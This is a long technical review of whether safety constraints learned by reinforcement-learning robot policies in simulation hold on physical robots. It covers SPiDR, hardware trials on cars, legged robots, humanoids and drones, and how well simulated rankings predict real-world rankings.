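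As and colleagues' own method, SPiDR (short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization"), makes the policy avoid situations in which the simulators' predictions differ. It changes domain randomisation in only one place, the cost. At each training step, it takes the current state and action and computes the next state in $n$ simulators with different physical constants. It then calculates how much the $n$ results vary in each coordinate and adds up the variances:

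$$v(s,a) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\big), \qquad \tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$, and $\lambda$ is now a fixed weight that the engineer chooses, unlike the adjustable penalty weight in a Lagrangian method. Any CMDP method can then train the agent on the higher cost $\tilde{c}$ with the original limit.

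In the braking example, suppose the simulators have friction coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0. If the robot brakes as hard as the floor allows, the results differ between simulators and the penalty is high. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, every simulated floor provides enough grip, so the results are identical and there is no penalty. To stop within a metre at that rate, the robot can drive no faster than 3.16 metres per second. At that speed it also stops in time on the real floor, where the coefficient is 0.6.

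This penalty depends on the situation, unlike a stricter limit. In a task where a cart swings a pole upright, As and colleagues found that the simulators' predictions differed more for stronger pushes. They differed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a small difference decides which way it falls.

The sim-to-sim tests of SPiDR covered six tasks: PointGoal2 from Safety Gym, four tasks from the Real-World RL suite, and the race car. The first five tests varied constants that training had held fixed, such as the length of the pole or the friction under a four-legged robot. The race car test used the simulator with tyre forces. With five seeds per method, SPiDR kept to the limit on all six tasks, while domain randomisation and training in a single simulator did not. On the race car, every other method, including RAMU, exceeded the limit. SPiDR's rewards were competitive on most tasks,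 and eight simulators were enough for safety in the three tasks that were tested with different values of $n$.

A separate group has tested SPiDR with less flattering results. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, compared it with their own method on PointGoal2 and on a driving task in which an automated car has to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The altered driving simulator had much weaker brakes than any that the agents had trained with. Average costs were:

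| Method | PointGoal2 (limit 10), training | PointGoal2, altered | Driving (limit 20), training | Driving, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 9.7 | 29.6 | 19.3 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.6 | 35.9 | 15.4 | 21.6 |
| Training against false sensor readings | 9.8 | 24.1 | 21.0 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 9.95 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.5 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 16.8 |

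On PointGoal2, all five methods met the limit in training with costs within half a unit of each other, so the training scores could not be used to predict that some costs would triple in the altered simulator. Domain randomisation did worse there than training in a single simulator. Liu and colleagues' method, which trains against false sensor readings, gave little protection against altered physics, much as randomising the wrong constant gave little protection in Queeney and Benosman's work.

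SPiDR slightly exceeded the limit on PointGoal2 and kept to it on the driving task. Han and Feng also observed that SPiDR sometimes avoids costs by stopping the robot. They trained with much wider ranges of physical constants than As and colleagues did, and they acknowledge that wide ranges can make SPiDR too cautious, so the comparison probably favours their method. Their method also has an advantage over SPiDR because it uses its first experiences in the new environment to infer what kind of environment it is in, and becomes less cautious as the estimate improves.

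### An error that every simulator shares

SPiDR comes with a proof of safety on the real system, but the proof assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the extra term in the bound. The engineer can't check this, because the extra term depends on the real dynamics. The variance $v$ is a substitute that needs only simulators. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$D(s,a) \le k_1 v(s,a) + k_2 \varepsilon + r(n)$$

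where $D$ is now the largest distance between any of the simulators and reality, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. The remainder $r(n)$ shrinks towards zero as the number of simulators $n$ grows. The term with $\varepsilon$ doesn't shrink. It measures how far reality can differ from the randomised simulators taken together, and the proof assumes that this is small.

An effect that is missing from every simulator causes no difference between their predictions, so it adds nothing to $v$, however many simulators are used. For example, the robot that brakes gently from 3.16 metres per second might have real brakes that respond a tenth of a second late. If none of the eight simulators includes this delay, they all give the same result and the penalty is zero. The real robot then travels an extra 32 centimetres and breaks its constraint.

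The race car result seems to contradict this, because the tyre forces were missing from every training simulator and SPiDR still kept to the limit. This is probably because situations that are hard to predict for a known reason are often hard to predict for an unknown one too. For example, a car that slows down because its throttle response is uncertain also puts less load on its tyres. This helps in practice only if the missing effect is worst where the known ones are, and the proof doesn't cover it. A sim-to-sim test can't show how often that happens, because the altered simulator contains only the differences a researcher thought to add, and finding the others requires data from the real machine.

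The choice of the weight $\lambda$ also depends partly on real tests. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost itself, trying the resulting policy on the real system, and lowering the weight until the real cost is close to the limit. Even the first trial is safe if the starting value is high enough, but judging that requires some idea of how wrong the simulator is. Lowering the weight then uses up the margin again, this time guided by measurements from the real system.

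### Disturbing the robot's own actions

Zubia and colleagues mix random noise into the agent's actions during training, so they don't need to list the uncertain constants. A robot that is heavier than the simulated one turns more slowly, which has much the same effect as a disturbed steering command, so an agent that copes with the noise may also cope with the extra mass.

One method trains an agent, called the guide, to move around safely in a simulator without a task. The guide then helps a second agent, the student, learn a task in an environment with different physics. The student acts until it incurs a cost, and the guide controls the rest of the episode. If the guide is safe under all dynamics within a large enough distance of the training simulator, it is provably safe in the new environment too, provided that the range of possible new dynamics is bounded and the cost limit there is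 no stricter. However, the required distance may be so large that no safe policy exists, and there is no general formula for how much noise achieves that distance.

They tested the guides in three navigation tasks built with Safety-Gymnasium, on 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its training value. The highest average cost over these combinations was:

| Weight of the noise | Easiest task (limit 5) | Middle task (limit 8) | Hardest task (limit 25) |
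|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
| 0.23 | 2 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 96 | 859 |

On the easiest task, a noise weight of 0.29 cut the worst-case cost from 805 to 3. On the hardest task, the same weight gave a higher worst-case cost than no noise. The experiments also included an adversary that disturbs the actions and a bonus for varied behaviour, but none of the reported guides met the cost limit in the worst case on either of the two harder tasks.

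A guide that doesn't meet that standard can still be useful. In the middle task, Zubia and colleagues made the robot 50 per cent heavier and halved the friction. Training was safe almost from the start with the guide from the 0.29 row, but not with a guide trained without noise. However, they trained only one batch of guides and warn that this is too few to compare noise levels. The results show that some of these guides are far more robust than others, but they don't give an engineer a basis for choosing a noise level for a new robot.

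## What happened when simulation-trained policies were tested on physical robots?

Researchers have run paired tests on wheeled, legged and flying robots, comparing how the same policy performs in a simulator and on a physical robot. Most of the robots could still do their task, but they tended to break their safety constraints more often than in simulation, and some policies that had passed in simulation were clearly unsafe on hardware. Most of the tests involved only a handful of trials, which is often enough to reveal that a policy is unsafe but too few to establish that it is safe.

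### Constraints that held in simulation and broke on the robot

The clearest test of whether a constraint carries over from simulation comes from As and colleagues. They trained policies entirely in simulation for a fast remote-controlled race car and for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. They then ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. Some policies were trained with their own method, SPiDR, which penalises situations where the simulators' predictions differ, and the others with ordinary domain randomisation.

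Both kinds of policy met the cost limit in simulation. On both real robots, SPiDR's policies still met it, while the others far exceeded it. As and colleagues repeated the Go1 test with a different learning algorithm and got the same result. Meeting the limit in simulation, which is all a benchmark can test, did not show which policies would be safe on the robots.

Being unsafe didn't earn the unsafe policies much extra reward. On the car, they earned less than SPiDR's policies because they often overshot the target. On the Go1, reward fell by a similar amount for both methods when the policies moved from simulation to the robot.

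RAMU, the method that gives bad outcomes extra weight, did much worse than SPiDR on the Go1. With RAMU, the robot followed its commands in 12 per cent of trials and fell over in the rest. With SPiDR, it never fell. In simulation, the two methods had performed about equally well on tasks from the Real-World RL suite. But As and colleagues ran RAMU with its default settings, and the CRAX experiments showed that an unsuitable default can badly hurt a method's performance. The result is therefore evidence against using RAMU untuned on a new robot, but weaker evidence of how it would perform with careful tuning.

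Constraints can slip even when a separate component enforces them. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, worked with the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 motorised joints. The robot had limits on its joint positions, joint speeds and motor torques, and its limbs had to stay clear of each other. They trained a policy with a safe reinforcement learning method that sometimes ends a training episode when the robot violates a constraint. On the real H1, this policy averaged 10.04 violations per second. (A violation can be as small as one joint moving slightly too fast, so this doesn't mean ten accidents a second.)

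They then added a safety filter. At every control step, the filter computes the joint accelerations that stay within all the limits and are as close as possible to the policy's output, then sends the motors the matching torques. In simulation, the filtered robot had no violations. The real H1 still had 0.80 violations per second, 92 per cent fewer than without the filter.

The remaining violations have a fairly simple explanation. To turn accelerations into torques, the filter needs an estimate of the outside forces on the robot, such as the push of the floor against its feet. If the estimate is wrong by $e$, the robot's real acceleration differs from the one the filter chose:

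$$\ddot{q}_{\text{real}} = \ddot{q}^{*} + M(q)^{-1} e$$

Here $q$ is the positions of the joints and body, $\ddot{q}^{*}$ is the chosen accelerations, and $M(q)$ is the robot's inertia. In the simulator, $e$ is practically zero. The real H1 has no force sensors, so the filter has to infer the forces from other readings, and the estimate lags whenever a foot hits the ground.

Muraccioli and colleagues show that if the error never changes a joint's acceleration by more than $\bar\delta$, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most $\bar\delta/\lambda$. Here $\lambda$ is a setting that controls how much a joint may accelerate as it nears the limit. With a hypothetical error of 5 radians per second squared and a $\lambda$ of 20 per second, the joint could exceed its limit by 0.25 radians per second. The guarantee does not hold if no set of accelerations satisfies all the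 limits at once.

The same filter eliminated violations on a Kinova Gen3, a robot arm with a fixed base. The arm was probably an easier case because it has no feet hitting the ground.

### How a safety score can stay level while collisions rise

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest hardware test, with 500 trials. In simulation, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot3 had to cross a 10-by-10-metre arena without hitting any of its eight cylindrical obstacles. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle added 1 to an episode's cost, and training limited the average cost of the worst episodes (the CVaR). For the real trials, the team moved the policy to a Clearpath Jackal, a larger wheeled robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulated arena.

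| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Overall safety rate | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The robot crashed about 40 times in 500 runs, yet its safety rate rose slightly. He et al. conclude that the policy maintains its "verified safety margins" in the real world and describe the transfer as successful.

The two results are compatible because of how the safety rate is defined. It is the share of moments, across all runs, that count as safe. A moment counts as safe if none of nine possible commands would take the robot into a collision before the next command is due. The nine are picked from the range of commands the policy could give if every input were off by up to 0.01.

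Most of a run that ends in a crash takes place well before the crash. On the Jackal, 91.0 per cent of the moments in collision runs counted as safe, so a robot that crashed like this in every run would still have a safety rate of about 91 per cent. If all runs are equally long, and 92 per cent of them have a safety rate of 99.9 per cent while the other 8 per cent have a rate of 91.0 per cent, the overall rate is 99.2 per cent, which matches the reported figure.

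The measure helps find risky moments in runs that ended well. In simulation, it ranked this policy above another that had a lower average cost but collided more often. But it can't replace a count of collisions. He and colleagues give no cost figures for the Jackal, so their results don't show whether the policy still met its training constraint on the robot.

If the 500 real runs were independent, the 40 crashes put the real collision rate between about 6 and 11 per cent. The simulated rate is less certain, because it comes from only ten pairs of start and goal positions per policy and had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points between seeds. The rise in collisions could therefore be smaller or larger than the reported factor of almost five. He and colleagues attribute the decline in performance to sensor noise and delays, but the change of robot may also have contributed. The laboratory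 copied the simulated layout, so the test also provides little evidence of how the policy would perform in an unfamiliar building.

A drone study shows how much a safety result can depend on where the boundary of the safe area is set. In *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) used eight-rotor drones weighing about 10 kilograms. A conventional controller steered the drone between waypoints, and a reinforcement learning agent adjusted the target speed by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction to counteract the wind. The agent had no separate cost limit, but its reward fell as the drone strayed from the straight line between waypoints. In simulation, the safe area was a corridor extending 2 metres from that line.

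They made five real flights outdoors, estimated the wind, and recreated the flights in the simulator:

| | Short route, simulated | Short route, real | Long route, simulated | Long route, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the line | 0.49 m | 1.18 m | 0.54 m | 1.29 m |
| Largest distance from the line | 2.00 m | 4.62 m | 2.04 m | 4.99 m |
| Time outside the 2 m corridor | 0% | 15.9% | 0.2% | 20.7% |
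| Time outside a 5 m corridor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The figures for the short route are averages over four real and two simulated flights.)

By the standard used in simulation, the drone was unsafe for between a sixth and a fifth of its time. Coursey and colleagues consider the safety adequate for many applications because no flight left a 5-metre corridor, though they say that what counts as adequate depends on the requirements. That is fair for a flight over open ground. But on the long route, in a single flight, the drone stayed inside the corridor by only about 1 centimetre, so a slightly stronger gust could have pushed it out. Vanderbilt University's summary of the work describes the flights as within safe limits of about 2 metres, which is true only of the average distance.

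Some papers report hardware results without numbers. Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl under limits such as a minimum or maximum body height, and a palm-sized Crazyflie drone to dodge moving obstacles. For the simulator, they plot the share of episodes with a violation, over five seeds. For the physical robots, the main text reports success but not the number of trials. The demonstrations show that the policies can work on real machines, which is an achievement for a humanoid, but readers can't estimate how often the policies fail.

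### What the simulators had left out

Coursey and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. They trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct measurements from simulated flights. Such a network reconstructs data poorly when it is unlike the training data, so large errors on a real flight show where that flight differed from the simulation. The errors were largest when the real drone flew south. The simulated drone always faced the same way, but the real autopilot turned the drone towards the next waypoint, so it faced the opposite direction on southward stretches. The errors were much smaller without the heading measurements.

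The biggest mismatch the study found between simulation and real flight was an autopilot setting, not wind or aerodynamics. Domain randomisation had varied the wind and the flight direction, but not the drone's heading. The study is more cautious about whether the heading also caused the extra deviation. Because all five real flights used the learned agent, the study can't show whether the agent kept the drone closer to the line than the conventional controller alone would have.

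Simulations also often omit computing time. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest at IROS 2022, a major robotics conference. Teams from around the world wrote controllers for a simulated Crazyflie drone in safe-control-gym, and the organisers then flew the same code on a real one in Toronto. The drone had to pass through a series of gates as fast as possible without hitting anything or leaving the arena. A run with any collision or constraint violation did not count as a success.

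The simulated part had four levels. Level 0 gave the controller perfect knowledge, level 1 varied the drone's mass and inertia, level 2 also moved the gates and obstacles, and level 3 changed everything again for each episode. The three finalists placed as follows for safety and speed:

| Team | Levels 0 and 1 | Levels 2 and 3 | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| USTC (China) | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Ekuflie (Argentina) | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
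| H2 (Singapore) | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The team Ekuflie won the two hardest simulated levels but came last of the three teams on the real drone. Its controller solved an optimisation problem at every step to plan the next stretch of flight. The simulator waited for each solution, which a real drone can't do. On level 3, Ekuflie's simulated flights took 10 to 11.5 seconds. *Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the real flights took about 21 seconds because the controller fell back on a more cautious mode. The team was less sure of the cause, but also thought delays were the most likely one.

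USTC's controller couldn't run in real time either. Its flight time rose from about 12 seconds on the harder simulated levels to 15.9 on the real drone. H2, whose method needed little computation, finished in about 11 seconds. The competition software measured each controller's computing time and issued warnings but set no limit, so teams could gain an advantage in simulation with calculations that were too slow for the real drone.

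Judging by ten real flights per team, safety still transferred well for all three controllers. The delays slowed the flights but didn't cause crashes, partly because Ekuflie had included a slow backup mode. The controllers' ranking didn't carry over, however, whereas in the invented example with algorithms A and B, the ranking carried over and the safety constraint didn't.

None of the three finalists used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. H2 planned its path with polynomial curves, and Ekuflie used model predictive control, a standard engineering method that needs no training. USTC also used conventional planning, but added a small neural network, trained on logs of 16 earlier flights, to estimate the drone's mass during flight. The organisers couldn't compare learning with conventional control as they had hoped, perhaps because the competition gave entrants little reason to use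 learning. One entrant wrote in a survey that the scenarios weren't diverse enough to require learning and that the scoring penalised time spent on it. On average, entrants rated the competition's relevance to learning at 3.1 out of 5.

The competition is therefore evidence about the simulator, which researchers also use as a safe reinforcement learning benchmark, and only indirect evidence about the algorithms. A trained policy might have suffered less from this fault, since a small neural network computes every command in the same short time.

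In a graduate course in Toronto that used the same simulator and type of drone, all eight student teams completed a real obstacle course with path planners that were again conventional. When the organisers later repeated flights from five of the teams, the real drone was on average about 9 centimetres from its simulated position, and the largest error in each flight averaged about 31 centimetres. Leaving 20 centimetres between the drone and an obstacle would be enough for the average error but not for an error of 31 centimetres.

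The simulator was accurate enough for moderate flying, but the gap grew as the students competed for faster times. The drone crashed on some fast, aggressive routes that had worked in simulation. One would expect this if errors grow with speed while the route leaves less room for them, as with the wheeled robot that has to stop within a metre.

### Learning on the robot itself

Safe exploration on real robots has a longer history than the recent benchmarks suggest. SAC-Lagrangian, now a common baseline in simulation, comes from a paper by Ha and others on learning to walk in the real world with minimal human effort, according to He and colleagues.

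The strongest recent evidence is still two race car experiments from ETH Zurich, in which Wendl and colleagues' method completed five training runs without breaking the limit and Vignola and colleagues' method completed three. If each run counts as one trial, the first method could still break the limit in up to 45 per cent of runs and the second in up to 63 per cent. The many episodes within each run don't tighten these bounds much, because they are far from independent.

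Unlike the zero-shot tests, these tests can show that a method was dangerous at first, even if it ended up safe. Wendl and colleagues' method is one way to combine simulation-trained policies with safe exploration, which As and colleagues name as a direction for future work.

### What a handful of clean trials can establish

The paired tests vary widely in size:

| Robot and method | Constraint | Real trials | Result in simulation | Result on the robot |
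|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car, domain randomisation | Average cost limit | 5 per policy | Within the limit | Far over the limit |
| Race car, SPiDR | Average cost limit | 5 per policy | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Go1, domain randomisation | Average cost limit | 10 per policy | Within the limit | Far over the limit |
| Go1, SPiDR | Average cost limit | 10 per policy | Within the limit | Within the limit, no falls |
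| Jackal | No collisions | 500 | 1.7% of runs collide | 8.0% of runs collide |
| Octocopter, short route | Within 2 m of the line | 4 | Never outside | Outside 15.9% of the time |
| Octocopter, long route | Within 2 m of the line | 1 | Outside 0.2% of the time | Outside 20.7% of the time |
| H1 humanoid with safety filter | Joint, torque and self-collision limits | Counted per second | No violations | 0.80 violations per second |
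| Crazyflie, three finalists | No collisions, stay in the arena | 10 per team | Safe | Safe, but two teams much slower |

SPiDR's ten trials on the Go1 without a fall rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only fall rates above 26 per cent. The total number of trials was probably larger. RAMU's success rate of 12 per cent can't come from ten trials, so it must pool several policies, and As and colleagues trained with five seeds. If each of the five SPiDR policies had ten trials without a fall, their average fall rate is below 5.8 per cent, with the same confidence. That would be a respectable result for the method, but someone who wants to use one particular policy would still have only that policy's ten trials to go on.

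The bound applies to falls, not to the cost limit. That limit is on an average, so a single trial can exceed it while the average stays within it. With only five trials on the car, one unusually good or bad run can change the average a lot, so "within the limit" is an estimate with a considerable margin of error.

Small tests can miss collision rates like the Jackal's. A robot that collides in 8 per cent of its runs has a 66 per cent chance of completing five runs without a collision, and a 43 per cent chance of completing ten. If He and colleagues had stopped after five runs, they would probably have seen no collisions. They needed a few hundred runs to show that the real robot collides more than 5 per cent of the time.

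Showing that a policy is unsafe takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe. A policy that failed only 5 per cent of the time would have about a one in 33,000 chance of failing at least four of its first five trials. The same small experiment therefore gives much firmer evidence that domain randomisation or an untuned RAMU can be unsafe on a real robot than that SPiDR is safe.

SPiDR's proof of safety can't make up for the small number of trials. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that its guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the individual policy on the machine. In current practice, they write, the decision to deploy rests on "unquantified judgment" or on trial runs of the policy whose safety is in doubt. Such trials are risky on a machine that can hurt someone, which may be one reason researchers keep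 them short.

### Do failures go unpublished?

Nobody knows how many policies failed on a robot and never appeared in a paper. Researchers have an incentive to report successes with their own methods. The team that developed SPiDR tested it against other methods, and only SPiDR passed. This may well be because SPiDR is better, but a team whose own method fails on the robot will usually adjust it and try again, and the paper will describe the version that worked.

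Even without any adjustment, selective publication can make the record misleading. Suppose 20 teams each have a policy that fails in 30 per cent of trials, and each runs five trials. The chance of a clean record is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so about three or four teams can be expected to have one. If only these teams publish, readers will see several robots with no failures and will have no way to tell that the true failure rate is 30 per cent. With 50 trials per team, a clean record would be practically impossible, so longer tests protect against selective publication as well as chance.

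Researchers do publish unfavourable results. Muraccioli and colleagues reported the violations that their filter didn't prevent, and the tables in the Jackal and octocopter papers include the Jackal's collisions and the octocopter's excursions. But both of those papers describe the transfer as successful or adequate, and someone who read only the abstracts would learn little about the increase in collisions or the time outside the 2-metre corridor. Coursey and colleagues also observe that most papers on transferring drone controllers from simulation to reality don't focus on how to measure whether the transfer worked.

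Selective reporting is less of a problem in competitions because the people who write the controller don't decide which results to publish. Ekuflie's team would have had a good paper from its simulated flights alone, which had a collision rate of 2 per cent over 100 runs at the hardest level, but the organisers also published the 21-second flights.

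## Do rankings in simulation predict rankings in the real world?

Rankings in simulation sometimes predict rankings in the real world. The drone competition's three finalists finished in a different order on the real drone than in simulation, but three teams are too few to show a pattern. Larger comparisons in general robot learning found correlations between simulated and real results ranging from about −0.5 to 0.99. These studies measured how well robots did their tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

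### How researchers measure agreement

Suppose researchers run three policies in a simulator and on a real robot, and record these success rates:

| | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Policy B | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Policy C | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A beats B on the robot, but B beats A in the simulator.

The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Here $r$ is 0.88, which is high mainly because policy C is much worse than the others in both tests.

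The Spearman correlation, $\rho$, ignores the scores and uses only the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ policies without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A and B each move by one place, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 2)/(3 \times 8) = 0.5$. Kendall's tau also uses only the order, and is the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is not, so tau is $2/3 - 1/3 \approx 0.33$.

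The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, takes account of how much a wrong order matters. For each policy, it finds the most serious ranking error that involves that policy, measured by the difference in real success rates, and then averages over policies:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

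where $R_i$ is policy $i$'s real success rate. The values for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the MMRV is 0.13. Lower is better. If A's real success rate were 0.71, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.5, but the MMRV would fall below 0.01, because someone who picked B by mistake would lose almost nothing.

None of these four measures tests whether the simulated scores are accurate. A simulator that reported half of each policy's real success rate would get a perfect result on all of them. The measures can therefore show that a ranking transfers, but not that a policy will stay within a limit in the real world.

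### A simulator that rewarded hitting walls

An early study shows how a flaw in a simulator's collision physics can distort a ranking. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory containing obstacles and copied it in Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator. They tested nine navigation models in the copy and on a real LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera.

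With the settings from a 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, and nine of the 36 pairs of models ranked in a different order in simulation than in reality. The main cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them. The agents had learned to use this to take shortcuts, but the real robot stopped when it touched a wall.

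A few changes to the simulator's settings raised the correlation for success to 0.84 and cut the number of reversed pairs to five. Kadian and colleagues picked the settings that gave the best correlation, so it would probably be lower for a new set of models. The original problem still matters for safety because the simulator was least realistic during collisions, which a safety cost is supposed to record, and agents could benefit from colliding.

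### Recent results, from 0.18 to 0.99

Most of the recent studies test vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn mainly from recorded demonstrations.

Two of the studies found almost perfect agreement between simulation and the real world. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and compared results from them with real-world results that other researchers had collected. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a robot's workspace in simulation from a short video.

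Agreement was weaker in the other three papers. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026) presents PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, software that estimates from video how far a robot got with its task, and applies it to a benchmark with simulated and real halves. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with the same real robot. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated scores with published real-robot results.

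| Study | Policies compared | Real trials | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, picking up objects | Several generations of models | 752 | Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98 |
| Sato and colleagues | 3 | 15 per policy and task | Pearson 0.98 and 0.99, MMRV 0 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | 1,115 in total | Average Spearman 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators |
| Ide and colleagues | 5 | Published results | Kendall's tau 0.60, MMRV 0.06 |
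| *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* | 9 | About 170 per model | Spearman 0.18 to 0.58 |

**Number of policies.** Sato and colleagues' perfect order is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random ranking of three policies has a one in six chance of being completely right. Ide and colleagues' tau of 0.60 for five policies means that eight of the ten pairs were in the right order, if none tied. A random ranking would do at least that well about 12 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues' result is harder to attribute to chance, because a Spearman correlation of 0.98 requires at least eight results, unless some tie.

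Policies that differ a lot in ability are easier to rank. In the PRM-as-a-Judge study, the best model succeeded in 17 per cent of real trials, and none of the other eight exceeded 5 per cent. The models in second to seventh place each succeeded three to eight times in about 170 trials, so their order could easily change if someone repeated the test. One of them, InternVLA-A1, came second on the real robots but tied for seventh in simulation.

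The Spearman correlation for success rates was 0.58, but the MMRV would be below 0.05, because the models that the simulator put in the wrong order had real success rates less than 5 percentage points apart. The simulator also correctly identified the best model. The correlation of 0.18 is for the furthest progress a model made in each trial. On that measure too, six of the nine models had real scores within 5 points of each other.

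The simulated and real halves of that benchmark mostly contain different tasks, which probably also lowers the correlations. Only six tasks appear in both. On these, the models' progress fell most from simulation to the real robot when sorting objects, hanging up mugs or inserting tubes, which require precise alignment or complicated contact. Stacking bowls and sweeping blocks transferred better, and the models did better at filling a pen holder on the real robot than in simulation.

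Contact is a known weakness of simulators. For example, current simulators still struggle to reproduce inserting a charger into a socket (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RobotArena ∞*). Kim and colleagues found high correlations for picking up objects, where a robot only has to lift the object by a centimetre. They also found positive correlations for opening and closing drawers and doors, but with more uncertainty because there were fewer real trials.

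*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared networks that turn camera images into a form a policy can use. Scores on a general benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with results on real robots, so networks that did well on the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. The correlation rose to 0.895 when the simulations matched the real conditions more closely.

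The three simulators in *A Practical Recipe* ran versions of the same nine tabletop tasks but differed widely in how well they predicted the real rankings. VLA-Arena reproduced the real ranking exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking had zero correlation with the real one when they changed the lighting and image quality. REALM, the best simulator, also came closest to matching how much each kind of change hurt performance on the real robot. A little extra training on data from REALM raised its average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. More training did not always help, because a model can start to memorise fixed movements. The real rankings are uncertain, since the researchers ran only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change.

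SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real scenes, had the lowest average, 0.40. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced SIMPLER, had reported strong correlations with real results. The later study used newer models and its own tasks, so it doesn't contradict the original result, but it suggests that a simulator validated for one purpose should be validated again before being used for another.

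Simulation can predict real performance without matching each real scene. Kim and colleagues compared large numbers of simulated scenes with real trials in other places, and still found the highest correlations of any study with more than three policies. This may be because averaging over many scenes removes the quirks of individual scenes.

Ide and colleagues show that changing the test settings can drastically change a model's score, even when the simulator and the model stay the same. A vision-language-action model predicts several movements at once, and the tester decides how many the robot carries out before it looks again. Increasing this number from 5 to 30 raised the success rate of a model called X-VLA from 0 to 94 per cent on one simulated arm. In another simulator, X-VLA and a model called π0.5 both succeeded about 98 per cent of the time with objects in their standard positions.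 When the researchers moved the objects by 4 to 12 centimetres, X-VLA's success rate fell to 22 per cent, while π0.5's fell only to 90 per cent.

Most such changes affected the size of a model's lead without reversing the order. This is more reassuring than the CRAX result, in which one training setting changed the winner. Testing with moved objects separated the models much better than the standard test did, but it did not predict the real ranking any better. Kendall's tau was 0.60 for both tests.

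### Why these results say little about safety

Most of these studies run the same trained policy in the simulator and on the robot, but an algorithm's ranking on Safety Gym also has to hold after the algorithm is retrained for the real machine. The study of visual networks comes closest to this situation, because researchers had to build each network into separate policies for the benchmark and for the robots. Its correlation of −0.475 for a general benchmark is a reason for caution about choosing an algorithm by its rank on a general safety suite, though the study concerns vision, not safety.

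Violations are also rarer than successes, so ranking policies by violation rate takes far more trials. Researchers need about 40 trials per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They need about 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 1 and 2 per cent, even though one rate is again twice the other.

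MMRV can mislead for rare events. Suppose three policies have real collision rates of 0.1, 1 and 3 per cent, and the simulator ranks them in reverse order. The Spearman correlation is −1, but the MMRV is only 0.026, which is better than the 0.030 that REALM achieved for success rates before the extra training. Someone who relied on this simulator would choose the policy that collides 30 times as often as the safest one. For safety, it would be better to compare the ratio of the rates, or to weight each violation by the harm it does.

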